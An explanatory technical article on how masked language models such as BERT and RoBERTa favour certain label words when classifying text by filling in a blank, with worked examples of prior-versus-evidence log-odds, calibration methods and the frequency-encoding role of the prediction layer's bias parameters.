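# Intrinsic bias in masked language models and its effect on zero-shot and few-shot classification

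## Classifying text by filling in a blank

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict words hidden in a text from the words on both sides of the gap. Google's BERT established the approach in 2018, and RoBERTa, a longer-trained successor from Facebook AI and the University of Washington, followed in 2019. Developers usually add a small classifier to such a model and train the two together on labelled examples. But a masked language model can also classify texts with no further training. Someone writes the task as a sentence with a blank, such as "It is about ___." after a news story, picks a word to stand for each class, and checks which of those words the model scores highest in the blank.

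The model raises the scores of some candidate words regardless of the story, sometimes by enough to change the predicted class. When this bias comes from pre-training, the general training a model gets before anyone gives it a task, it is usually called intrinsic bias. Researchers have traced it to features of the training text, measured it with inputs that carry no information, and proposed several ways to remove it.

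### Pre-training and the prediction layer

Pre-training needs no labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained BERT on text from books and Wikipedia, split into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000). They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of those with [MASK], which marks a blank, swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged. The model predicts the original token at every picked position, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the right answer.

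In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept this objective but changed other parts of the training. They chose new blanks each time a text went through the model, whereas BERT had reused a fixed set, and they dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage follows another. They also trained on over 160GB of text instead of 16GB. This included 63 million English news articles, so RoBERTa had trained on a great deal of journalism before it was used to classify news.

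What happens at the blank is a short calculation. After the last layer, each position in the text has a hidden state $x$, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write the rest out for BERT:

$$x' = \mathrm{GELU}(xW_{\mathrm{FC}} + b_{\mathrm{FC}}), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(x')\,W_{\mathrm{emb}} + b_{\mathrm{last}})$$

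The first formula multiplies the state at [MASK] by a matrix, adds a list of constants, and applies GELU, a smooth function that squeezes negative numbers towards zero. Layer normalisation (LN) then subtracts the mean of the resulting list, divides by its spread, rescales each entry and adds a second list of constants, $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ has one column for each vocabulary word. A word's raw score, its logit, is the dot product of the normalised state and the word's column, plus the word's own constant from $b_{\mathrm{last}}$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The three lists of constants are the same for every input.

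### One news headline, step by step

AG News is a standard test for this kind of classification. According to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), it draws on articles from more than 2,000 sources and has four classes (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech), each with 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items. *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) prints a sample World item with the headline "On front line of AIDS in Russia."

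The fixed wording that goes around the input is the template. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, use "It is about [MASK]." for AG News, so the model receives:

> On front line of AIDS in Russia. It is about [MASK].

Next comes the verbalizer, the mapping from classes to words in the vocabulary. He and colleagues map the four classes to the label words "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Technology". RoBERTa computes a logit for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens at the blank, and the classifier throws away all but these four. Suppose they come out as follows (the numbers are invented for easy arithmetic):

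| Label word | Logit | Exponential | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6 | 403.4 | 64.4% |
| Sports | 3 | 20.1 | 3.2% |
| Business | 5 | 148.4 | 23.7% |
| Technology | 4 | 54.6 | 8.7% |

"World" has the largest share, so the predicted class is World, which is correct. In general form the calculation is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_{v(y)})}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \exp(z_{v(y')})}$$

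where $x$ is now the input text, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, $y$ is one of them, $v(y)$ is its label word, and $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$ at the blank once the template has been put around $x$.

The sum runs over the label words only. "Health" might well have a higher logit than any of the four label words in this example, but it would not affect the result. The 64.4% is therefore the share for "World" among the four permitted answers, not the probability that the model would fill the blank with "World". Restricting the sum does not change which label word has the highest probability or the ratio between any two of them. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, equals the difference between the two logits, which is 6 − 5 = 1 for "World" against "Business". Adding a constant to one label word's logit changes its log-odds against every other label word by that constant.

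Most of the vocabulary for this method comes from Schick and Schütze (2020), whose *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* introduced the term "verbalizer". They call templates "patterns". They wrote six patterns for AG News and tested RoBERTa-large on them without fine-tuning. Accuracy averaged 69.5% over the six and reached 79.4% with the best one. An ordinary classifier built on the same model and trained on ten labelled examples scored 25.0%, the same as random guessing. He et al. got only 47.0% from RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning, using their own template and a sample of 800 test items, so accuracy depends a good deal on the template's wording.

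The result also depends on the label words, and there is no single right choice. For the class World, *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) starts from "politics" instead of "World". It then gives each class a list of words, such as athletics, gymnastics and soccer for Sports, and averages their probabilities. The blank holds only one token, but many words split into several, so Hu and colleagues average the scores of the pieces. Others avoid meaningful label words by listing the classes in the prompt as A, B, C and D and letting the model fill in a letter.

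### Zero-shot, demonstrations and fine-tuning

In zero-shot classification, the model keeps its pre-trained parameters and is given no labelled examples of the task. The literature applies the term "few-shot learning" to two different ways of using a handful of labelled examples.

One way to use labelled examples is to put them in the prompt as demonstrations. *Contrastive Learning for Prompt-Based Few-Shot Language Learners* (2022) defines a demonstration as a labelled text in the same template, with the label word written where [MASK] would be. For movie reviews, one demonstration that He and colleagues use is "Compellingly watchable. It is great." The demonstrations follow the text to classify, which keeps its blank, and the model's parameters do not change. Only a few demonstrations fit, since BERT and RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot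 Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) sample one example from each class at a time, which for AG News would mean four labelled headlines after the one to classify.

The other is prompt-based fine-tuning, which updates the model's parameters on the labelled examples while keeping the blank, the template and the label words. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classification formula assigns to the correct class. Standard fine-tuning replaces the word-prediction layer with a new output layer that has random starting values. For two classes and RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new parameters, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no parameters, and the model keeps predicting masked words as it did in pre-training. With 16 examples per class, it reached 92.7% accuracy on movie-review sentiment,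 against 81.4% for standard fine-tuning. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 77.2%, against 48.4%.

Those experiments also gave an early sign of the problem with label words. Gao and colleagues kept the sentiment template fixed and changed only the words. "Great" for positive and "terrible" for negative gave the 92.7%, and swapping them gave 83.2%. "Cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still gave 91.5%, so fine-tuning can teach the model an arbitrary mapping from words to labels, but swapping them gave 86.2%. The cat and dog comparison is weak evidence because results with "dog" for positive varied widely between training samples (a standard deviation of 5.4 points). The swap of "great" and "terrible" is easier to interpret. The model's existing associations conflicted with the swapped labels, and 32 training examples did not fully overwrite them.

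Demonstrations and fine-tuning also combine, so He and colleagues test four set-ups: with and without demonstrations, and with and without fine-tuning.

### Two overloaded words

"Bias" has three meanings in this literature and "calibration" has two, sometimes within one paper.

The label prior is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the label words when the input contains no information about the class. With four classes, an even prior would be 25% each. Intrinsic bias is a departure from an even prior that results from pre-training.

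Bias parameters, which are distinct from intrinsic bias, are the additive constants in a network's layers, such as the three lists in the prediction layer. The name is an old technical term and doesn't imply a fault. In RoBERTa, they make up less than 0.1% of all parameters. Both meanings of "bias" are relevant to the work of He and colleagues, who even out the label prior by adjusting only the bias parameters. Some models have few bias parameters to adjust. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues removed them from every layer except the final output layer in ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT from the companies Answer.AI and LightOn (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024).

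Social bias, the everyday sense of "bias", means that a model treats groups of people differently or repeats stereotypes about them. Much of the earlier work on removing "intrinsic bias" from language models was about social bias. A strong leaning towards "Technology" over "Sports" is intrinsic bias but not social bias.

Calibration can mean removing the label prior from predictions. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) describes methods of this kind as typically subtracting a reference point from the log-odds. In the older sense, a classifier is calibrated if, among the items it labels with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on fast classifiers, uses the word this way.

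The two properties are independent, so a method can remove the label prior completely and still leave the model overconfident. For example, doubling all four invented logits for the Russian headline keeps "World" as the top label but raises its share from 64.4% to 86.5%. Doubling the logits for every input leaves accuracy unchanged and keeps an even label prior even, but raises the model's confidence.

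### Where these models are used now

Engineers usually call BERT and similar models encoders, to distinguish them from large language models that write text from left to right. Encoders are still used because they are small and cheap to run. According to Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, they account for the majority of model downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository, and the most popular are still the original BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, which date from 2018 to 2022. They are used for semantic search, spam and topic classification, filtering toxic prompts before they reach a larger model, and deciding which tool or model should handle a request. Roitman estimates that a specialised classifier takes 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds.

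Newer encoders mostly build on ModernBERT, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. *MoganBERT-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, describes ModernBERT's design as the de facto basis for encoders in particular languages, and lists mmBERT, which extends the design to more than 1,800 languages. *TabiBERT* (2025) names German and Japanese versions and others for clinical text and radiology reports, and *moBERTo* (2026) adds a Portuguese version. Training methods are also changing. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports better results when an existing encoder is trained on left-to-right prediction for a while and then returned to filling in blanks.

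Few of these systems classify text by filling in a blank. Most use a trained output layer, and the dominant zero-shot method for encoders uses a model trained on sentence pairs to predict whether a text implies a label. Intrinsic bias in label words therefore directly affects only the minority that classify through the [MASK] token. Clavié and colleagues recently trained ModernBERT-large, which has 0.4 billion parameters, on 20 million question-and-answer style examples in which the answer was a single masked token. On a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, it scored 43.1%, compared with 45.8% for the much larger Llama 3.2 1B. RoBERTa-large scored 33.1% after the same training, and it also scored far lower than ModernBERT-large on two zero-shot classification tasks. Clavié and colleagues suspect that ModernBERT's larger and more varied pre-training text explains most of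 the gap.

With plenty of labelled data, filling in a blank classifies text about as well as a standard output layer. After full fine-tuning on AG News, filling in the blank reached 95.24% accuracy and the output layer 95.34%.

Filling in blanks can also generate text. A masked diffusion language model, such as LLaDA, starts from a row of [MASK] tokens and fills them all in over several passes. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, over twenty times as many as RoBERTa-large, but its answer to a classification question still starts as a blank with a logit for every word. Guo and Yuan measured the log-odds between pairs of label words at that blank and found pairs for which the same word scores higher whatever the question.

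## How a preference for certain words changes the predicted label

A bias changes the predicted label by changing the log-odds between label words. These log-odds are the sum of a part that is the same for every text and a part that depends on the text.

### Splitting a score into prior and evidence

Write $T$ for the template, $x$ for the text and $v$ for a label word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a text occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

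$$\mathrm{PMI}(v; x \mid T) = \log \frac{P(v, x \mid T)}{P(v \mid T)\,P(x \mid T)}$$

The joint probability $P(v, x \mid T)$ equals $P(v \mid x, T)\,P(x \mid T)$. Substituting this cancels $P(x \mid T)$, and rearranging what remains gives

$$\log P(v \mid x, T) = \log P(v \mid T) + \mathrm{PMI}(v; x \mid T)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word at the blank. The first term on the right is the word's prior in this template. The PMI is positive if the text makes the word more likely than usual, negative if it makes the word less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

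Suppose "Technology" has a prior of 4% and "Sports" a prior of 0.2% (the numbers are invented). A report on a tennis final lowers "Technology" to 1% and raises "Sports" to 0.8%. The PMI is log(1/4) = −1.39 for "Technology" and log 4 = +1.39 for "Sports", so the text is clear evidence for "Sports". The predicted label is still "Technology", because its prior was 20 times as high.

Subtracting the equation for one label word from the equation for another gives the log-odds:

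$$\log \frac{P(v_1 \mid x, T)}{P(v_2 \mid x, T)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(v_1 \mid T)}{P(v_2 \mid T)}}_{\text{offset } a} + \underbrace{\mathrm{PMI}(v_1; x \mid T) - \mathrm{PMI}(v_2; x \mid T)}_{\text{evidence } e(x)}$$

For "Technology" against "Sports" in the tennis report, the offset $a$ is 3.0 and the evidence $e(x)$ is −2.8, so the model favours "Technology" by 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the evidence equals $\log P(x \mid v_1, T) - \log P(x \mid v_2, T)$, which measures how much more likely the text is with $v_1$ in the blank than with $v_2$. The model picks $v_1$ whenever $e(x)$ exceeds $-a$, so a skewed prior moves the decision boundary away from zero, where an even prior would put it.

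The identity holds algebraically for any reference probabilities in place of $P(v \mid T)$, as long as the second term changes to match. A masked language model doesn't supply a probability for whole texts, so researchers have to choose where the prior comes from. They use null inputs or average the model's predictions over real texts. Hu and colleagues averaged over 200 unlabelled training texts. If most of those texts had been about technology, a high average for "Technology" would have been partly justified, and subtracting it would have removed some evidence along with the bias.

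### An offset of 2

The damage an offset does depends on its size relative to the evidence. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the favoured class is the one whose label word has the higher prior. Suppose also that the evidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that its mean is +1 for texts of the favoured class and −1 for texts of the other class.

With an offset of 0, a text gets the favoured label when $e(x) > 0$. For texts in the favoured class, $e(x)$ is normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation above zero, so 84.1% of them are labelled correctly. The other class is the mirror image, so overall accuracy is also 84.1%.

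An offset of 2 corresponds to a prior of 88% against 12%. A text now gets the favoured label when $2 + e(x) > 0$, or $e(x) > -2$. This threshold is three standard deviations below the mean for the favoured class, so 99.9% of its texts get the right label. It is only one standard deviation below the mean for the other class, so 84.1% of those texts get the wrong label and 15.9% get the right one. Accuracy is the average of 99.9% and 15.9%, or 57.9%. The share of texts with the favoured label is the average of 99.9% and 84.1%, or 92.0%.

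| Offset | Prior of the favoured word | Favoured class correct | Other class correct | Accuracy | Texts given the favoured label | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 99.9% | 15.9% | 57.9% | 92.0% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 100.0% | 2.3% | 51.1% | 98.9% | 0.92 |

The last column gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the log-odds rank the texts. The curve plots the share of correctly detected texts against the share of false alarms as the decision threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random text from the favoured class scores higher than a random text from the other class. The difference between two such scores is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41.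 Its mean is therefore 2/1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations above zero, and the probability that it is positive is 0.92. The offset is part of both scores, so it cancels in the difference and cannot change the order of the texts, however large it is. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 brings accuracy back to 84.1% with no change to the model.

Guo and Yuan give a formula for the highest accuracy a classifier can reach when it favors one label. If it assigns one label to a share $p$ of the texts in a balanced two-class test, its accuracy cannot exceed $0.5 + \min(p, 1-p)$. In the example, $p$ is 92%, which makes the limit 58.0%. The classifier reaches 57.9%, so almost all its errors result from the imbalance in its predictions.

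Real models show the same gap between ranking and accuracy. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) tested GPT-2 XL, which predicts text from left to right, on movie-review sentiment with four demonstrations in the prompt. The average area under the curve typically exceeded 0.95, while F1, which combines precision and recall, hardly reached 0.8. Changing the mix and order of the demonstrations affected F1 a lot and the area very little, so the demonstrations mostly shifted the offset. In one illustration, the estimated prior is 96% for "positive" and 4% for "negative". To cancel this prior, the classifier would answer "positive" only when the odds of "positive" exceed 24 to 1, a log-odds threshold of 3.2.

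The evidence for masked models is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues divided each label word's probability by its average over the 200 texts, which gives the exponential of the PMI. With RoBERTa-large, no labelled examples and one word per class, this raised the score on Amazon reviews from 80.2% to 91.4% and on Yahoo question topics from 45.4% to 58.0%. On AG News, the average over four templates rose from 75.1% to 79.9%, and the standard error fell from 6.2 points to 0.7. Much of the difference between those templates therefore probably came from differences in offset.

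### What a score near chance can mean

The model in the last row of the table ranks texts as well as the model in the first row, but its accuracy of 51.1% makes it look as if it knows nothing about the task. He and colleagues found a real case of this with RoBERTa-large. On Subj, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, the model scored 50.8% with no labelled examples. Dividing its label probabilities by those it gave for a short text from the same domain raised accuracy to 64.0% without changing any parameters.

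A score near chance can also mean that the evidence is weak. Guo and Yuan studied 45 combinations of model and label-word pair that showed label collapse, meaning the model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label. Subtracting the test texts' average log-odds from each text's log-odds balanced the predicted labels in all 45 cases but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the log-odds carried no information about the text, so the correction replaced mostly identical answers with balanced guessing. The prompts contained eight demonstrations, so these average log-odds do not come from pre-training alone. For RoBERTa-large, weak evidence is a serious possibility on some tasks, given its low zero-shot scores in the tests by Clavié and colleagues.

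### When the test set is skewed too

A skewed prior can raise accuracy if the test set is skewed in the same direction. If 90% of the texts in the worked example belonged to the favoured class, the offset of 2 would give 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 15.9% = 91.5% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the unbiased model. The offset improves accuracy whenever the favoured class makes up more than about 81% of the texts. If it made up only 10%, the same model would score 24.3%. The area under the ROC curve is 0.92 in each case. The answers in LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge, are also skewed, so a prior can raise accuracy there in the same way.

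The effect on the score depends on the metric. On a test set where 90% of texts belong to one of two classes, always predicting that class gives 90% accuracy. F1 averaged over the classes (macro-F1) is only 47%, because the other class, which is never predicted, scores zero. Weighted F1, which weights each class by its frequency, is still 85%. He et al. use weighted F1 for their three imbalanced sentiment datasets, so a prior that favors the most common class could raise those scores.

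How closely a model's average predictions match the actual class frequencies varies by task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured this for models that return probabilities over a list of options supplied by the user. Their measure was the share of probability that would have to move to make a model's average prediction equal the class frequencies. Among the models tested without task training, this gap was at most 3.3% on CLINC150, a set of user requests sorted by intent, but 17% to 38% on financial sentiment and 23% to 27% on hate speech. Individual predictions can still be wrong when the averages match, and the match lasts only while the class frequencies stay the same. In the paper's example, complaints to a bank rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage.

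The correct adjustment is to remove the model's prior and put in the real class frequencies:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\, p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability and $q$ the true one. Most methods assume that all classes are equally common, so $q(y)$ is the same for every class and can be ignored. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* lists this assumption as its main limitation. It reports that two standard ways of estimating the real class frequencies without a large labelled set gave inconsistent results, especially with many classes.

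### One word that absorbs several classes

With more than two classes, the model predicts the class whose label word has the highest sum of log prior and PMI. A favoured word takes texts from every class whose own word would otherwise lead it by less than the offset. In the invented scores for the Russian headline, "World" led "Technology" by two points, so an extra 2.5 for "Technology" would make it the predicted label. A match report in which "Sports" led "Technology" by five points would keep its label. Classes close in topic to the favoured word therefore tend to disappear from the predictions first, along with those whose label words respond weakly to the text. A word's prior may also be low because its synonyms take part of the probability, a problem known as surface form competition.

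Suppose a classifier is otherwise perfect, but its preference for one label word makes it predict that word's class for every example from $k$ other classes. If all $K$ classes are equally common, accuracy falls to $1 - k/K$. On AG News, which has four classes, each class lost this way lowers accuracy by 25 points. On DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, each lowers it by about 7 points, so a model with good evidence on every class could still score 71% because it mislabels every example from four of them. Per-class accuracy would reveal this. Correcting the bias takes 13 offsets, one for each class except a reference class, whereas a two-class task needs only one.

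Badly estimated offsets can do more damage than the original bias. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests contextual calibration zero-shot, dividing each label's probability by its probability on a null input. On AG News, three left-to-right models had macro-F1 scores between 54.3 and 58.5 before this correction and 10.0 after it, the score for always giving the same answer. The chosen class then has 25% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 40%, and the other three classes score zero, so the average is 10%. On DBPedia all three models fell to 1.0, also the constant-answer score. He and colleagues saw a much smaller loss on DBPedia with RoBERTa-large, whose accuracy fell from 58.2% to 54.1% when they corrected its output scores.

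### When the preference changes with the text

The explanation so far applies when every text has the same offset. The offset can differ if a text contains words that shift the prediction towards a label for reasons unrelated to the text's class. He and colleagues describe one example, association bias, in which a term appears in the pre-training text mostly alongside one sentiment. The prediction for a restaurant review that mentions the term would then lean towards that sentiment, whatever the reviewer thought.

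Suppose that half the reviews in the worked example mention a term that adds 2 to the log-odds for "positive", and the other half mention a term that subtracts 2. Accuracy is again 57.9%, but exactly half of the predicted labels are positive and the average offset is zero. The bias therefore doesn't show in the label counts, and subtracting the average offset leaves the predictions unchanged. The area under the curve is still 0.92 within each half, but falls to 0.73 for all reviews together, because a negative review from one half often outscores a positive review from the other. The best single threshold gives 67% accuracy, because it corrects one half but gives almost every review in the other half the same label. Restoring accuracy to 84% requires a separate threshold for each half.

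*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) writes the true log-odds as the model's log-odds plus two corrections, a constant for the difference in priors and a term that depends on the text. Methods that subtract a fixed offset assume that the second correction is zero. Gundem and colleagues instead fit $w \cdot m(x) + b$ for each class against a reference class, where $m(x)$ is the model's log-odds, $w$ a slope and $b$ a constant. With two classes, any positive slope gives the same labels as some fixed offset. A negative slope reverses the ranking, which no offset can do. In their example, a model with 30% accuracy reaches 50% with the best offset and 80% when the ranking is also reversed.

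In the literature, "rotating" the boundary can also mean a milder change that keeps the texts in the same order. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes contextual calibration as a rotation. When the two label probabilities are the axes of a plot, dividing them by the priors tilts the line that separates the labels. On the log-odds scale, the same division shifts the boundary.

Gundem and colleagues' clearest result comes from SST-5, which grades movie reviews on five levels from very negative to very positive. With eight demonstrations, the left-to-right model Qwen2-7B-Instruct was 24% accurate. Fixed-offset methods reached 25%, and fitting slopes as well reached 44%. The fitted slope for "negative" against "very negative" averaged −0.19, so the model's preference for one of those words was only weak evidence, and it favoured the other label. Better offsets explain part of the overall improvement,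 because a version that fitted only the offsets, with all slopes fixed at 1, also beat the earlier methods. Fitting slopes also doubles the number of values to estimate from a handful of labelled examples, and the method's scores varied more than those of the fixed-offset methods.

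## Word frequency and the prediction layer

A model might prefer one label word whatever the text, most obviously because that word is more common. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, called a model's preference for answers that are frequent in its pre-training text "common token bias". They studied GPT-3, which predicts text from left to right. On LAMA's factual questions, it often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one. On DBPedia, where all 14 classes are equally common, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It also tended to predict label names more often if they were more frequent in Google Ngrams, a word-count database, with a correlation of 0.67.

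A correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation between classes, which leaves a lot of room for other causes. With only 14 classes, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. He et al. applied the idea to masked models and described five of their eight datasets, including AG News and DBPedia, as potentially affected. Examining the prediction layer gives more direct evidence about masked models.

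### Why training favours frequent words

Each vocabulary word has its own constant in BERT's prediction layer, and pre-training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Let $p_v$ be the probability of word $v$ at some blank. If the constant for $v$ rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate of $p_v - 1$ at blanks where $v$ is correct and $p_v$ at all other blanks. The loss can only be at a minimum if these rates cancel out over the whole training text, which means

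$$\sum_{\text{all blanks}} p_v = \text{number of blanks where } v \text{ is correct}$$

When the training loss is at its minimum, the average probability the model assigns to a word equals that word's share of the correct answers. Pre-training masks words at random, so this share is the word's frequency in the corpus.

A perfect model would also meet this condition, because it would put all its probability on "the" exactly where "the" belongs. Frequency matters as a prior when the context leaves the answer open. If the context carries no information, predicting the frequency distribution gives the lowest expected loss. If "great" were eight times as common as "terrible" in the training text, the best log-odds at such a blank would be log 8 ≈ 2.1 in favour of "great".

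Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, compared the predictions of Pythia 410M, a left-to-right model, with the word frequencies in its training corpus. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions were to those frequencies.

The prior can also affect judgements in which frequency should play no part. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) measures this with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, which makes one of them ungrammatical. A good model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The paper compares accuracy on the third of the pairs where frequency most favours the grammatical sentence with accuracy on the third where it most favours the ungrammatical one. For standard models, including RoBERTa-base, the gap was as high as 13.7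 percentage points. The researchers retrained these models from scratch on about 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of RoBERTa's original training text, so the released RoBERTa may show a smaller gap.

### Three lists of constants in BERT

Of the three lists of constants in BERT's prediction layer, $b_{\mathrm{FC}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ have 768 entries each in BERT base, and $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ has one for every vocabulary word. To see which of them can favour a label word on every text, let $h(x)$ be the state at the blank for text $x$ just before the layer adds $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$, and let $w_v$ be the column of $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ for word $v$, also called its output embedding. The logit is then

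$$z_v(x) = h(x)\cdot w_v + b_{\mathrm{LN}}\cdot w_v + b_{\mathrm{last},v}$$

and the log-odds between two label words are

$$z_{v_1}(x) - z_{v_2}(x) = h(x)\cdot(w_{v_1}-w_{v_2}) + \underbrace{b_{\mathrm{LN}}\cdot(w_{v_1}-w_{v_2}) + b_{\mathrm{last},v_1} - b_{\mathrm{last},v_2}}_{\text{the same for every text}}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $b_{\mathrm{LN}}\cdot w_v$ is 3.1 for "great" and 2.0 for "terrible", and that their entries in $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ are −0.4 and −0.5. The fixed difference between their scores is then 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ together multiply the odds of "great" over "terrible" by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ on every review. The bias $b_{\mathrm{FC}}$ adds no such fixed term, because GELU and the normalisation mix it with values that depend on the text.

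Kobayashi and colleagues tested the three lists by removing them one at a time. They hid words in 5,000 passages of web text, as in pre-training, and averaged BERT's predicted probabilities over all the blanks. They then compared this average with the word frequencies in BERT's training text using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They ran the same test on GPT-2, which has $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ but not the other two lists. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between a word's frequency and its value of $b_{\mathrm{LN}}\cdot w_v$.

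| Model | Divergence, all constants kept | Without $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ | Without $b_{\mathrm{FC}}$ | Without $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ | Correlation of $b_{\mathrm{LN}}\cdot w_v$ with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | – | – | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | – | – | 0.43 |
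| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | – | – | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | – | – | 0.70 |

In both BERT models, removing $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ nearly doubled the divergence, while removing either of the other lists barely changed it. Without $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$, common words became less likely and rare words more likely.

It is a little surprising that $b_{\mathrm{last}}$ matters so little, because it has a separate entry for each word and could store the frequencies directly. Engineers often set a classifier's final constants to the class frequencies before training. But the condition on average probabilities doesn't determine which part of the network satisfies it. In BERT, training put most of the adjustment into the much shorter list.

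Removing $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ left BERT's predictions far from flat. If a word's frequency were exactly proportional to one over its rank, a flat distribution over 30,000 words would diverge from the corpus by about 1.4 or 3, depending on which is the reference. BERT without $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ has a divergence of 0.39 and still predicts mostly common words, as it should, because most blanks in ordinary text hide common words. Some of the original divergence of 0.20 may come from the difference between web pages and BERT's training text.

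### A frequency direction

The high correlations in the last column mean that the output embeddings of common words tend to point further along $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ than those of rare words. Adding this vector to the state at the blank therefore raises the logits of common words relative to rare ones. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed this direction from BERT base's output embeddings, the average cosine similarity between them (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Frequency therefore accounted for part of the embeddings' similarity.

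The states $h(x)$ were almost at right angles to $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08 in BERT base, though two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that the frequency bias is absent from the state until the prediction layer adds it. For classification, this means that most of the frequency preference is in the part of the log-odds that is the same for every text, so subtracting one offset per label word should remove it. However, the result is an average over blanks in running text, and they did not test classification.

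### The parallel with unbalanced classes

The problem has a close relative in image classification, where a training set may contain 100 times as many pictures of one class as of another. A classifier that always picks the common class then has a low overall error rate. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, aim instead to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates of the individual classes. The best prediction under this measure is the class that makes the input most likely. By Bayes' rule, that is

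$$\arg\max_y P(x \mid y) = \arg\max_y \left[\, s_y(x) - \log P(y) \,\right]$$

where $s_y(x)$ is the logit of class $y$ in a model that predicts the ordinary probabilities $P(y \mid x)$. The correction subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. Menon and colleagues also describe a version that builds the correction into training. During training, it adds the log frequencies to the logits inside the loss, so the network itself doesn't have to learn them. At prediction time, it leaves them out.

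Kobayashi and colleagues see a similar arrangement in language models, with words as the classes. Adding $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ corresponds to adding the log frequencies during training, and deleting it afterwards corresponds to leaving them out. The parallel is loose because a released BERT normally keeps $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ when it makes predictions, so it behaves like the uncorrected classifier.

The $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ term improves word prediction. Removing it raised the perplexity of GPT-2 small, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, from 19.4 to 65.9, but raised that of GPT-2 XL only from 11.4 to 12.1. Halving $b_{\mathrm{LN}}$ in GPT-2 large made the generated text more varied and raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9. Larger models can apparently do without much of this term, probably because they predict rare words better from context.

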